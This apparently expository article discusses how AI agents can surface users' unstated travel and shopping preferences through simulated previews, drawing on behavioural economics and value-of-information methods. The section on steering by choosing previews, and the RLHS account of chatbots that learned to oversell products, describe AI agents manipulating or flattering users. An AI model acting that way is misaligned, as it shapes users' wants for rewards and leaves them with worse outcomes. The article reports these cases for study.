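# Finding users' unstated constraints and preferences by previewing what an AI agent might do

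## Why instructions leave things out, and what a preview adds

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out multi-step tasks for a person. It can search for flights and buy one, or read a codebase and change it. The person gives it an instruction, which usually leaves out many of the things that will decide whether they like the result. Preference elicitation means finding out the rest. The obvious method is to ask. Another is to work out several things the agent might do, predict the result of each, and show the person these predictions before the agent acts.

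He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, illustrate the second method with an agent booking a multi-city trip. The agent prefers path A, which is cheaper than the alternatives and leaves one hour to change planes. Most agents today would propose path A and wait for approval, and a user who sees a good fare and nothing wrong with it might well approve. He and Lim's agent first simulates several paths. It finds that path A has a 30% risk of delay because the connection is so short. Path B, a later flight with a longer layover, has no delay risk and costs $50 more. Path D lands at a different airport.

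None of this was in the request. The user learns from path A that the cheap fare carries a risk, and from path B what it costs to remove it, so a vague wish for a smooth journey becomes a decision about whether to spend $50. Their choice also informs the agent. Suppose the paths differ only in price and risk of delay, and the user compares them by average cost, counting a delay as a cost. Then choosing B means that a delay is as bad for them as losing at least $50 / 0.30, or about $167, and choosing A means that it is no worse than losing that amount. Hardly anyone would think to put such a figure in a request. Path D adds an option the user had not considered, and they may find that the other airport is nearer to where they are staying, or that they do not care which one they use.

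### Terms

A *trajectory* is a sequence of an agent's actions and the states they lead to. A *decision point* is a step at which the agent could reasonably act in more than one way, such as the choice of connection above. A *preview* is a simulated trajectory that the agent shows the user, with its main consequences, before committing to it. A *feature* is a measurable property of a trajectory. If price and delay risk are the only features and path A costs *p* dollars, path A is the pair (*p*, 0.30) and path B is (*p* + 50, 0).

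A *latent preference* is an unstated reason for the user to favour one outcome over another, for instance that they would gladly pay $50 for a safe connection. The user can give it up if the alternative is good enough in other respects. A *latent constraint* is an unstated condition that rules an outcome out, whatever its other advantages. If the user has to be at a wedding by six, no discount makes up for landing at seven.

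### What people leave out

People sometimes leave things out because they forget them, even when they know the decision well and care about it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had recently made. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of 28. On average, the 62 who completed the task correctly had listed 6.0 of the objectives they ticked, and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. Checklists encourage people to tick items, so the 7.6 probably overstates what they had missed. The students' rankings are stronger evidence, because 71% had not listed at least one of the objectives they then ranked in their top five, and 10% had not listed the one they ranked first.

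Requests to agents also leave things out. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that language models infer 41.1% of unspecified requirements by default. Users cannot count on this, however, because incomplete prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording.

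### Constraints of the user and constraints of the task

The source of a missing constraint determines who can supply it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents and grouped the constraints and preferences they heard about by source. Internal factors come from the traveller, such as a child's nap time or a dislike of revisiting places. External factors come from the destination and apply regardless of what the traveller wants. One travel agent had clients who bought tickets to Paris during the 2024 Olympics and expected to go sightseeing as if the Games were not on. Integrative factors come from the way the parts of a plan fit together. For example, a booked flight fixes a time and a place that the rest of the plan has to fit. The categories overlap. One man's wish to watch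 the sunset in a park began as a personal intention, then depended on when the sun would set, and ended up restricting the rest of his day.

For an agent, external factors and many integrative ones are constraints of the task. They include dependencies (one booking requires another), timing conflicts, and limits such as the number of seats left. The agent can find them without the user's help if it looks. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included such constraints in travel-planning tests, such as attractions that were closed on the planned day and flights with few tickets left. An agent could discover them only by querying the right tool. The models available in January 2026 had more trouble detecting these constraints than following the user's stated requirements.

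A fair objection to previews is that the agent need not involve the user if the missing requirement is already in the environment. Liu and colleagues give the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Nobody wants that, so the agent has no reason to ask about it or show a comparison. It should read the logs and write a retry that charges once. By Liu and colleagues' count, 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in the coding sessions could have been inferred from the project.

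That share comes from software, where teams keep unusually good records of what a project needs, and it would probably be lower for planning a holiday. An agent may also miss a requirement that it could have inferred. On a benchmark of 64 software and research tasks by the same team, the success rates of eight frontier models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when a partial instruction replaced the full specification. Most failures came from poor use of the evidence, and in some of them the agent never opened the record that contained the answer. Previews alone do not fix this, because an agent that has not read the payment logs will simulate a future in which each customer pays once, and the user will approve it.

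Previews are most useful when a choice depends on both a fact about the task and a preference of the user. The agent can look up the short connection, but it can't find out by searching whether the traveller thinks avoiding a 30% risk is worth $50.

### Four ways a requirement can be missing or unsettled

Users also differ in how fully they have worked out their own requirements. The classification and examples below come from *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark in which agents shop and book travel for simulated users (programs that play the user). The examples concern a flight to New York.

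| Kind | The user at the start | Example | What brings it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Has the preference but did not mention it | The travel dates, which the user forgot to give | A question |
| Flexible | Has the preference but would give way on it | Would rather avoid a layover, but will accept one to keep the price down | Finding out what it costs to insist |
| Unachievable | Has a preference that nothing available satisfies | A budget below every fare on offer | Learning that it cannot be met, and what comes closest |
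| Triggered | Has not yet formed the preference | Wants checked luggage, having seen a fare that includes it | Seeing the option or fact that prompts it |

When a user has withheld a preference, asking is more direct than showing a preview. For example, the agent can ask when the user wants to fly. The question has to be specific, though. Bond's students had in effect answered the open question "what matters to you?" and still left out much of what they cared about.

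When a preference is unachievable, asking the user about it can get a clear answer without solving the problem. One travel agent whom Sun and colleagues interviewed described clients who want to go to the Maldives but have only four days, much of which the flights alone would use up. These clients know where they want to go and how long they have, but not what the trip would look like in that time. A simulated itinerary would show them.

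A direct question cannot uncover a triggered preference, because the user has nothing to report yet. One traveller in the same study saw a picture of red maple leaves while browsing suggestions for a trip to Japan. She then began looking for places where the autumn colour would still be visible on her dates. If someone had asked her beforehand what she wanted from the trip, she could have given a long, honest answer without mentioning maples.

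The agent could have asked whether she would like to see autumn leaves, but that question already does part of what a preview does, because it mentions the fact that would prompt her preference. Someone also has to think of maples first. And people often cannot answer even when the question names the right thing. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer outright or request examples or a technical explanation. Nobody answered all ten outright. When people requested examples, they then stated a preference in 85% of cases, and when they requested an explanation, they did so in 75%.

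The study counted any written answer as a preference, so these figures do not establish that the answers would have guided a real purchase. The results for explanations also suggest that a few sentences about a fabric can sometimes be enough, without a simulation. It is also unclear whether the examples uncovered a preference or created one, which affects how much weight an agent should give the answer.

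### Showing the search instead of one step

He and Lim propose *simulation-in-the-loop* to address an imbalance between what an agent can explore and what the person supervising it sees. When an agent plans, it can explore a tree of possible actions and their consequences. It may use beam search, which keeps only the few most promising partial plans at each stage, or Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and concentrates on the branches that have gone well. The user sees only one branch of this tree, often only one step of it, and has to imagine the rest. People are bad at this, especially when an early choice has effects much later.

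He and Lim propose that the agent show the user part of the tree. At a decision point, it generates several trajectories and annotates each with its likely risks, opportunities, trade-offs and uncertainties. The user compares them before the agent acts. He and Lim distinguish this from planning, which looks for the best path. The distinction is useful here because an agent can only search for the best path if it knows what the user would count as best, and it lacks that information.

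The designer of a preview has three settings to choose. *Lookahead depth* is how far each simulation runs. A preview of only the next step would show the fare for path A but not the missed connection, while in a preview of the whole trip, later predictions would depend on earlier uncertain ones. *Breadth* is how many futures the user sees. With only one, the user has nothing to compare it with, and a dozen nearly identical flights would make path D hard to notice. A short list can also omit options the user would want to know about. In the study by Sun and colleagues, a traveller noticed that a chatbot's recommendations left out a famous zoo that had come up in his ordinary web search. *Granularity* is the amount of detail. Running a piece of code gives a detailed result but takes time, whereas a language model can sketch an outcome quickly but may omit or invent something important.

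*From Control to Foresight* is a perspective paper with no user study, and the trip, including the 30% and $50 figures, is an illustration. He and Lim point out that simulations may be wrong, that most possible futures are not worth anyone's attention, and that comparing several of them is tiring. A one-line warning about the short connection would have been a simpler way to expose the flaw in path A. The previews also show the price of avoiding the risk and the existence of the other airport, but whether that information is worth the extra effort has to be tested case by case.

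Putting the proposal into practice involves the following steps:

1. Establish what a user's reaction to a preview is worth as evidence.
2. Decide whether to act, ask a question or show previews.
3. Simulate the possible courses of action, and check how far the simulations can be trusted.
4. Choose the few that are worth showing.
5. Vary them so as to isolate any hidden constraint.
6. Show them, and interpret the response.
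7. Test whether the user ended up with a better result.

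## What a reaction to a preview can and cannot tell you

Suppose the traveller with the one-hour connection looks at the previews and picks path B, the safer flight for $50 more. The agent can't tell from this click whether the traveller already had the preference or formed it while looking at the previews. They may have missed a connection last year and decided never to risk it again, in which case the agent can rely on the preference when it books their next trip. Or they may never have thought about connections until they saw a 30% risk next to a fare, in which case a different screen might have led to a different answer.

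A mistaken belief can also produce that click. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who takes a long way round and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may like the café and have taken the detour to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. They may equally have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. Evans and colleagues weigh such explanations with Bayes' rule:

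P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ stands for everything about the person that affects their choices, including what they value, what they believe, how easily they give in to temptation and how randomly they choose. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses the doughnut shop two times out of three, and the model still gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café.

The more strongly a preview's display favours an option, the less an agent learns when a user picks it, so the agent has to include the display in its calculation. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a user already cared enough about connections to pay $50 and that they had no view. Users who cared pick path B 95% of the time, and users with no view pick it half the time. If the user picks B, the agent should put the chance that they already cared at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or 66%. If the display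 favours B so strongly that 75% of users with no view pick it, and users who cared still pick it 95% of the time, the chance falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or 56%.

Asking users where a preference came from may not help much. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that generates several versions of a text, finds the stylistic dimensions on which they differ most, and turns these into sliders. Sixteen writers tried it and found the sliders useful, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. For some, a slider put a name to a vague intention, while others found a quality they said they could not have named beforehand. Since people can care about a quality they cannot name, neither response establishes where the preference came from.

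### Constructed and discovered preferences

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews decades of experiments and concludes that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. Much of the evidence concerns preference reversals, in which a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one such experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

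If people simply reported a stored value, they would rank the bets the same way both times. Slovic's explanation is that pricing a bet draws attention to the sums of money, while choosing between bets draws more attention to the probabilities. When the prizes were cinema passes, restaurant dinners and the like instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. An agent may therefore get inconsistent answers if it asks "which flight do you want?" and "how much would you pay to avoid the delay?"

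If people construct their preferences, a measurement may have no existing preference to match. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from this literature, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999), one source of the comparison, proposes a "building code" for preferences. Following such a code means checking whether the person understood the options, considered what mattered to them and faced the trade-offs when forming the preference.

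The rival account is the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott holds that each person has coherent preferences which their choices do not always reveal. Biases affect those choices when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough practice and enough at stake, the choices settle on what the person wanted all along. DiscoverLLM, a method for training assistants to help users work out what they want, likewise assumes that users already have intents to discover.

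If the agent shows the traveller the same previews again and gets the same answer, that does little to show whether they discovered the preference or constructed it. If Plott is right, experience should bring their answers closer to their underlying preference, whatever they saw first. But a traveller who constructed the preference may also repeat their answer because they remember it, though they are more likely to change it if the agent changes the wording or the alternatives. A better test is to start people from different arbitrary points and see whether their answers converge with experience.

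Evidence on whether repeated experience makes people's choices more consistent is mixed. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott would expect this result, but people could also learn to avoid the penalties without discovering anything about what they want. Sugden and his co-workers tested Plott's hypothesis in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and found that violations of standard decision theory often persisted after repeated experience with money at stake. In any case, hardly anyone books the same holiday often enough to get this kind of practice.

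### Arbitrary numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) report the best-known test of different starting points. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a box of chocolates. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer could lead to a real purchase. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. A number that affects later judgments in this way is called an anchor.

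The students agreed much better about which products were worth more. Over 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

Shoppers may not know what a keyboard is worth, so Ariely and colleagues turned to an experience that people could sample in full. They played 132 students an unpleasant 30-second noise through headphones, then asked some whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and asked a control group neither question. Over nine trials, all the students named the payment they would need to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 60 cents among students who had been asked about 50 cents, 40 cents among those asked about 10 cents, and 44 cents in the control group. All the groups sensibly wanted more for longer noises, but the gap between the groups did not shrink significantly over the nine trials,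 even though the students kept hearing the noise.

This counts against Plott's hypothesis, but nine trials with small payments are a limited test of it. Ariely and colleagues addressed some of the obvious objections in two further experiments. In one, they made the noises and payments ten times as large, and the effect remained. In the other, small groups of students bid against one another. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups with different anchors did not converge on a common price. An agent that tells a user what similar travellers paid could pass on an arbitrary number in the same way.

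In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each with its own anchor. The anchors rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for others. For the last noise, the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63. The first anchor influenced their prices more than the most recent one did.

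Later attempts to repeat the findings on products have often found weaker effects. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that repeated the manipulation with ordinary goods and found very weak effects. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the evidence on such valuations as inconsistent. Anchoring in general has much better support. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations. However, the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had incentives to answer well, and Ariely and colleagues' product experiment had both features.

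We therefore shouldn't expect an arbitrary number on a screen to triple what someone will pay, but the price in a preview is relevant to the user's decision. A user who sees that a safer connection costs $50 has reason to think that safety costs roughly $50, and may judge the next offer against that price, perhaps rightly.

The agent could calculate from the flight choice that a delay has a minimum cost of about $167, and the experiments matter most for this figure. The choice itself may be quite stable, since people in these experiments could rank things more reliably than they could price them, but the dollar figure is much more doubtful. If the agent had opened with a $300 upgrade, the traveller might have accepted a higher price for safety and then kept their later answers in line with it. Several consistent answers would make the estimate look precise even if it were wrong.

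### The other options on the screen

The options a user turns down can also affect what they pick. Suppose the flight previews also included a path C, which has no risk of delay, like path B, but costs $90 more than path A instead of $50 more. Nobody should choose C, because B is equally safe and cheaper, but showing C can make B look like good value.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tested this kind of decoy in six product categories, including cars, restaurants and beers. They compared students' choices between two options with choices from the same two plus a third that was clearly inferior to one but not the other. On average, adding the decoy raised the share of the option it was inferior to by about nine percentage points. This is hard to explain if people arrive with a fixed ranking, because a new option could then only take choices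 away from the existing ones.

The effect depends heavily on how the options appear. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies that generally found it only when numbers described the options. It tended to disappear when people saw a picture or experienced part of the product directly. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which produced it reliably. The effect is therefore a poor guide to how people shop in general. But flight previews list fares and risks as numbers, the format in which decoys have worked best.

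Seeing alternatives can also change a choice for good reasons. A traveller who learns from path D that flights to the other airport cost half as much may sensibly reconsider the rest.

### Liking the preview and liking the result

A person might react to previews consistently and still dislike what they get. Choosing from previews involves predicting how one will feel about a future event, which psychologists call affective forecasting. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reviews evidence that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, partly because they concentrate on the event and forget how much else will be going on.

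Comparing options side by side may make this worse. In *Location, Location, Location*, Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) followed college students assigned to dormitories by lottery. The students greatly overestimated how much their dormitory would affect their happiness a year later. They had given too much weight to physical features, which visibly differed between dormitories, and too little to social life, which was good in most of them. Previews that highlight the differences between options introduce the same bias. If two hotels differ mainly in their lobbies, for example, a traveller may choose the one with the better lobby even though they will spend most of the holiday elsewhere.

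Researchers dispute the size of the error. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that many studies had asked people to predict their feelings about an event but later asked how they felt in general, which would make the predictions look exaggerated. Gilbert and Wilson rejected this explanation. The disagreement matters less when a user chooses between previews, because they only have to predict which option they will like better, not how much better.

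Results are more encouraging from investment experiments in which people sampled possible outcomes before committing money. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, had participants divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read a numerical description of the risky fund. Others drew simulated returns from it, or used a tool that combined this sampling with a graph. Those who sampled returns put more into the risky fund and gave lower estimates of the chance of a loss. They were no less satisfied with the returns they received. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, also found that people understood the risks better after sampling. Many switched to riskier products and did not regret it.

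These results support simulation because people understood the product better and did not come to regret taking more risk. Taking more risk would not be an improvement in itself. But the experimenters drew the real returns from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so the previews were accurate by design. An agent forecasting delays or hotel noise has no guarantee of being accurate. Participants also learned their results soon afterwards, while someone who moves house because of a preview will still be learning the results years later.

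*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested elicited preferences on real posts. Its 400 participants first described the social media feed they wanted. A language model then interviewed about half of them, offering examples and raising cases they had not considered, while the rest revised their descriptions using similar written instructions. When the interviewed participants saw feeds built from their two descriptions, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their original description and 23% were neutral. Participants without an interviewer split almost evenly. On average, what people said in response to the examples led to posts they liked better, but the study did not follow them through months of using the feed.

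*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated consequences for a different purpose, to improve the feedback that trains a model. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Someone who rates shopping advice immediately must guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. Liang and colleagues found that chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to make products seem better than they were. Satisfaction with the advice rose while the purchases suited the buyers less well. In their alternative, people rate the advice only after seeing a simulation of what follows, such as buying a television and finding that it lacks the feature they wanted. Chatbots trained this way gave more useful advice, including in tests with human participants.

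Previews should therefore continue the simulation past the purchase and ask for a reaction at the end. The experiments show less about preferences that are still forming, because their shoppers had definite requirements from the start but lacked a true belief about whether the product met them.

### Experiences that no preview can replace

Some outcomes may be impossible to evaluate in advance, however good the simulation, as the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone who has never tasted durian cannot work out its taste from descriptions. Someone without children likewise cannot know beforehand what having a child is like, and having one may also change what they care about. Paul concludes that they cannot decide rationally by imagining the experience and asking how much they would value it, because they cannot know that value until they have had the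 experience. A preview of life with a child would show the broken nights and the school run, but not what it is like to love that child.

Richard Pettigrew (2015), in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory*, replies that not knowing how much you will value something is a form of uncertainty, which decision theory can handle. Suppose 70% of people like you turned out to value an experience at 10, and the other 30% at −5. Its expected value for you is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5. Paul worries that this approach replaces your own perspective with statistics about strangers, in a decision where your perspective ought to count.

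For smaller decisions, other people's reports seem to be a rather good guide. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009), women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. They predicted more accurately from another woman's rating of her date with the same man than from his profile and photograph, though most expected the opposite. An agent previewing a year abroad should probably include reports from people who have already done one.

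In three other studies, Ariely and colleagues found cases in which people still did not know whether an experience was good or bad after sampling it. This is a problem for Paul's view that having an experience reveals its value. It also gives reason to doubt that a more realistic preview would settle the question.

### Steering by choosing the previews

If the options on the screen help form a preference, whoever chooses them has some power over what the user ends up wanting. An airline's agent could steer a user toward extra-legroom seats by showing three comfortable flights in them and one cramped alternative, even if every preview is accurate. The agent need not intend to manipulate anyone. If its training rewards bookings or approval, it may learn which sets of previews lead to them.

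*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem of an agent whose actions can change the preferences of the person it acts for. The usual model assumes a fixed reward function, which scores each action in each state by how much the person values it. In the paper's model, this function depends on a parameter θ that describes the person's current preferences and can change over time. The agent's actions affect both the next state of the world and the next value of θ, so it is unclear which θ the agent should use to judge its success.

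For example, a seat upgrade might cost $120. Before seeing any previews, the traveller would value the extra legroom at $20, so buying the upgrade would leave them $100 worse off. After several previews that make the seat look comfortable, they value the legroom at $200, so buying the upgrade would leave them $80 better off. An agent that maximises satisfaction at the time of booking has a reason to show those previews. An agent that sticks to the original preferences doesn't, but it would also have had no reason to show the traveller to Japan a picture of maples.

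Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the agent should aim for, including the person's initial preferences, their final preferences and whatever they prefer at each moment. Each definition either allowed influence that seems clearly undesirable or made the agent too cautious to be useful. The researchers did not find a formula that separates helping someone form a preference from manipulating them, so a designer has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and look for signs of the unacceptable ones.

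### Checks on a reaction

Changing the order of the previews can reveal the influence of whichever came first. This test is weak with a single user, because a number they saw early may still influence them after the agent reorders the list. A provider with many users can run a better test by randomising the order from the start. If travellers who see the $300 upgrade first pay more for a safe connection than those who see the $50 one first, the order is affecting their answers, though the provider can't tell which travellers it affected.

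The agent can test whether path C, which the user has already rejected, acted as a decoy by replacing it with another path and seeing whether the user still prefers B to A. If the preference flips, it depended on which third path was shown. The agent should then check whether the user had learned anything useful from C before dismissing the flip as a bias.

Asking again later can reveal that the first answer came from haste or a passing mood, but a user who remembers that answer may repeat it to be consistent. The agent learns more if it presents the same trade-off in another form, such as with trains instead of flights. A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because the user's circumstances may have changed since the first answer.

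The reason a user gives is most useful for catching mistakes about the facts. "I can't risk missing the last train" reveals a latent constraint, and if the last train runs at midnight, later than the user thought, it also reveals an error that the agent can correct. A good reason is weaker evidence that the user had the preference before seeing the preview. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they often explained the choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

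Another check is to put the same decision to the user in two ways and let them say which answer they stand by. Sugden's emails with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggest this. In Kahneman's example, people who have lost a ticket on their way to the theatre are often unwilling to buy another, while those who have lost the same amount in cash will still buy one. He had observed informally that people who answered the ticket question first often changed their minds after hearing the cash version, while people who heard the cash version first stuck with buying. They seemed to regard the cash version as the better guide to what they wanted. In other problems, people who saw that their answers conflicted could not say which was right. Sugden doubts that people have a stable view of which framing represents them best.

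If the traveller says that the direct choice between flights reflects what they want and the dollar figure was a guess, the agent should keep the choice and discard the figure. If they cannot decide between their conflicting answers, the agent should not record a preference, and a refundable fare may be the best thing to offer. A successful preview is also harder to define for such a user, because they had no earlier preference for the result to match.

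## Deciding whether to act, ask or show a preview

A preview takes the user's time and attention, and their reaction to it is imperfect evidence of what they want. It is worth showing only if the reaction could change what the agent does and the likely improvement is worth that time and attention. The same applies to asking a question. When neither is worthwhile, the agent should proceed with the task.

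In the 1960s, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and then Ronald Howard, worked out how much a decision-maker should pay for information. The same rule applies when an agent decides whether to act, ask or show a preview. A *query* is any question or set of previews the agent gives the user to learn what they want. Its *value of information* is the expected improvement in the final decision from what the agent learns.

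Let θ stand for what the user wants, and let U(a, θ) measure how well action a suits a user who wants θ. If the agent acts at once, the best it can expect is

V(act) = max over a of Σ P(θ) U(a, θ)

If it queries first, it sees a response y, revises its probabilities, and chooses the best action in the light of that response:

V(query) = Σ P(y) × [max over a of Σ P(θ | y) U(a, θ)]

The value of information is V(query) − V(act). The agent should query only if this value exceeds the burden on the user, and it should choose the query with the largest surplus. It repeats the calculation after each response and stops when no further query meets this condition.

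A query takes time and effort, but it cannot otherwise lower the expected value of the decision, because the agent is free to ignore the response. It adds nothing, though, if the agent would do the same thing whatever the response. If the user has to travel and only one flight has seats left, the agent gains nothing by finding out how they feel about layovers.

### A worked example

In this invented version of the flight booking, the user mainly cares about price with probability 0.7 and must arrive on time with probability 0.3. If they mainly care about price, path A is worth 100 to them and path B is worth 50. If they must arrive on time, path A is worth 0 and path B is worth 80.

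If the agent acts now, path A has an expected value of 0.7 × 100, or 70, and path B has 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80, or 59, so it should book A. An agent that knew which kind of user it had would book A for the first kind and B for the second kind, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80, or 94. The most any query can add is therefore 94 − 70, or 24.

The agent could ask, "How important is it that you arrive on time?" Most people would say it was important, so suppose the answer points to the right kind of user only 60% of the time. The agent could also preview both paths, including what happens if the connection fails, and suppose that it then reads the user's reaction correctly 90% of the time. In 66% of cases the reaction to the preview suggests a price-minded user, the agent books A, and these cases contribute 0.63 × 100, or 63. In the other 34% it books B, and these contribute 0.27 × 80 + 0.07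 × 50, or 25.1. If either query costs the user 5 in time and effort, the options compare as follows:

| What the agent does first | Expected value | After a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it books path A | 70 | 70 (no cost) |
| Asks the question (60% reliable) | 70.4 | 65.4 |
| Shows the preview (90% reliable) | 88.1 | 83.1 |

Only the preview is worth the effort. It would still be worthwhile if it took more effort to read than the question, as long as that effort was below 18.1.

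The question performs so poorly because its answer should rarely change the booking. Path B becomes the better choice once the chance that the user must arrive on time exceeds 38.5%. An answer suggesting that the user must arrive on time raises that chance from 30% to 39%, just above the threshold. If the answers were less than about 59% reliable, the question would be worth nothing, even though it would still slightly reduce the agent's uncertainty.

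Now suppose the agent is already 98% sure that the user is price-minded. Booking A has an expected value of 98, and perfect knowledge of the user's preferences would raise this only to 99.6. No query could add more than 1.6, so the agent should act without designing one.

The stakes matter as well as the agent's confidence. If arriving late meant missing a wedding, and so was worth −500 to the user who must be on time, booking A would be worth only 88 at the same 98% confidence. Perfect knowledge would add 11.6, and the 90% preview would add about 5.5, just enough to make it worth showing. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would treat the wedding and an ordinary trip alike. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises such thresholds for this reason, and because designers have to tune them for each task. Its agents weigh the expected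 benefit of asking against the mental effort it requires, in settings from casual games to medical diagnosis.

The same idea can show whether an agent asked good questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gives an agent planning tasks in which only a human operator knows some of the facts. A solver calculates how much worse the plan could be if the agent never learned a given fact, so the value of asking about it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The tasks also include control facts that don't change the best plan.

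### Stopping

After the preview in the worked example, the agent should check whether a second query would be worthwhile. If the reaction suggested that the user is price-minded, the chance that they must arrive on time is now 4.5%. Knowing for certain whether they must would add 3.6 to the expected value of the agent's choice. That is less than the penalty for any query, so the agent books A.

If the reaction suggested that the user must arrive on time, the chance that they must is now 79%. Perfect knowledge would add 10.3, so another query might be worthwhile, but a second preview that is as reliable as the first and has independent errors would add only 2.9. The agent should therefore book B, although there is about a one in five chance that the user would have been happier with A.

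An agent that considers one query at a time can stop too soon. Suppose a flight is worth 60, and a train is worth 100 if the user both travels light and doesn't mind arriving late, but nothing otherwise. The agent gives each condition an independent 50% chance. Asking about only one condition wouldn't change the agent's choice, because even after a favourable answer the train would be worth only 50 on average. Knowing both would raise the expected value from 60 to 70, but an agent that judges each question separately will ask neither. One preview of the train journey could test both conditions.

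### Estimating the value with a language model

The worked example supplies probabilities and values that an agent would normally have to estimate. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, obtain them from a language model, without training it for the purpose. Their method is called REVOIR, and in its basic form it repeats these steps:

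1. *List what the user might mean.* The model proposes several possible intents and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The agent rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as probabilities.
2. *Estimate the value of acting.* The agent drafts an action, and the model scores how well it would serve each possible intent. The weighted average, less any cost, is the value of acting.
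3. *Estimate the value of asking.* The agent drafts several questions. For each question and each intent, the model plays a user with that intent and writes an answer. The agent updates its probabilities, drafts a new action and scores that. It averages the results and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
4. *Compare the two.* If the best question is worth more than acting, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

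One of the ambiguous questions in their tests was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The agent might propose that the user means either the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. If it simulates asking which one, each answer leads to a different actor, so asking is useful. It wouldn't be if the same actor had played Santa in both films.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a pair of questions like those about the train, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't estimate the value of a question about an intent that the model failed to propose in the first step.

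Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on a household benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). An agent prepares breakfast in a text-only kitchen for one of 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. The agent learns these preferences only by asking, and small programs check how many it satisfied.

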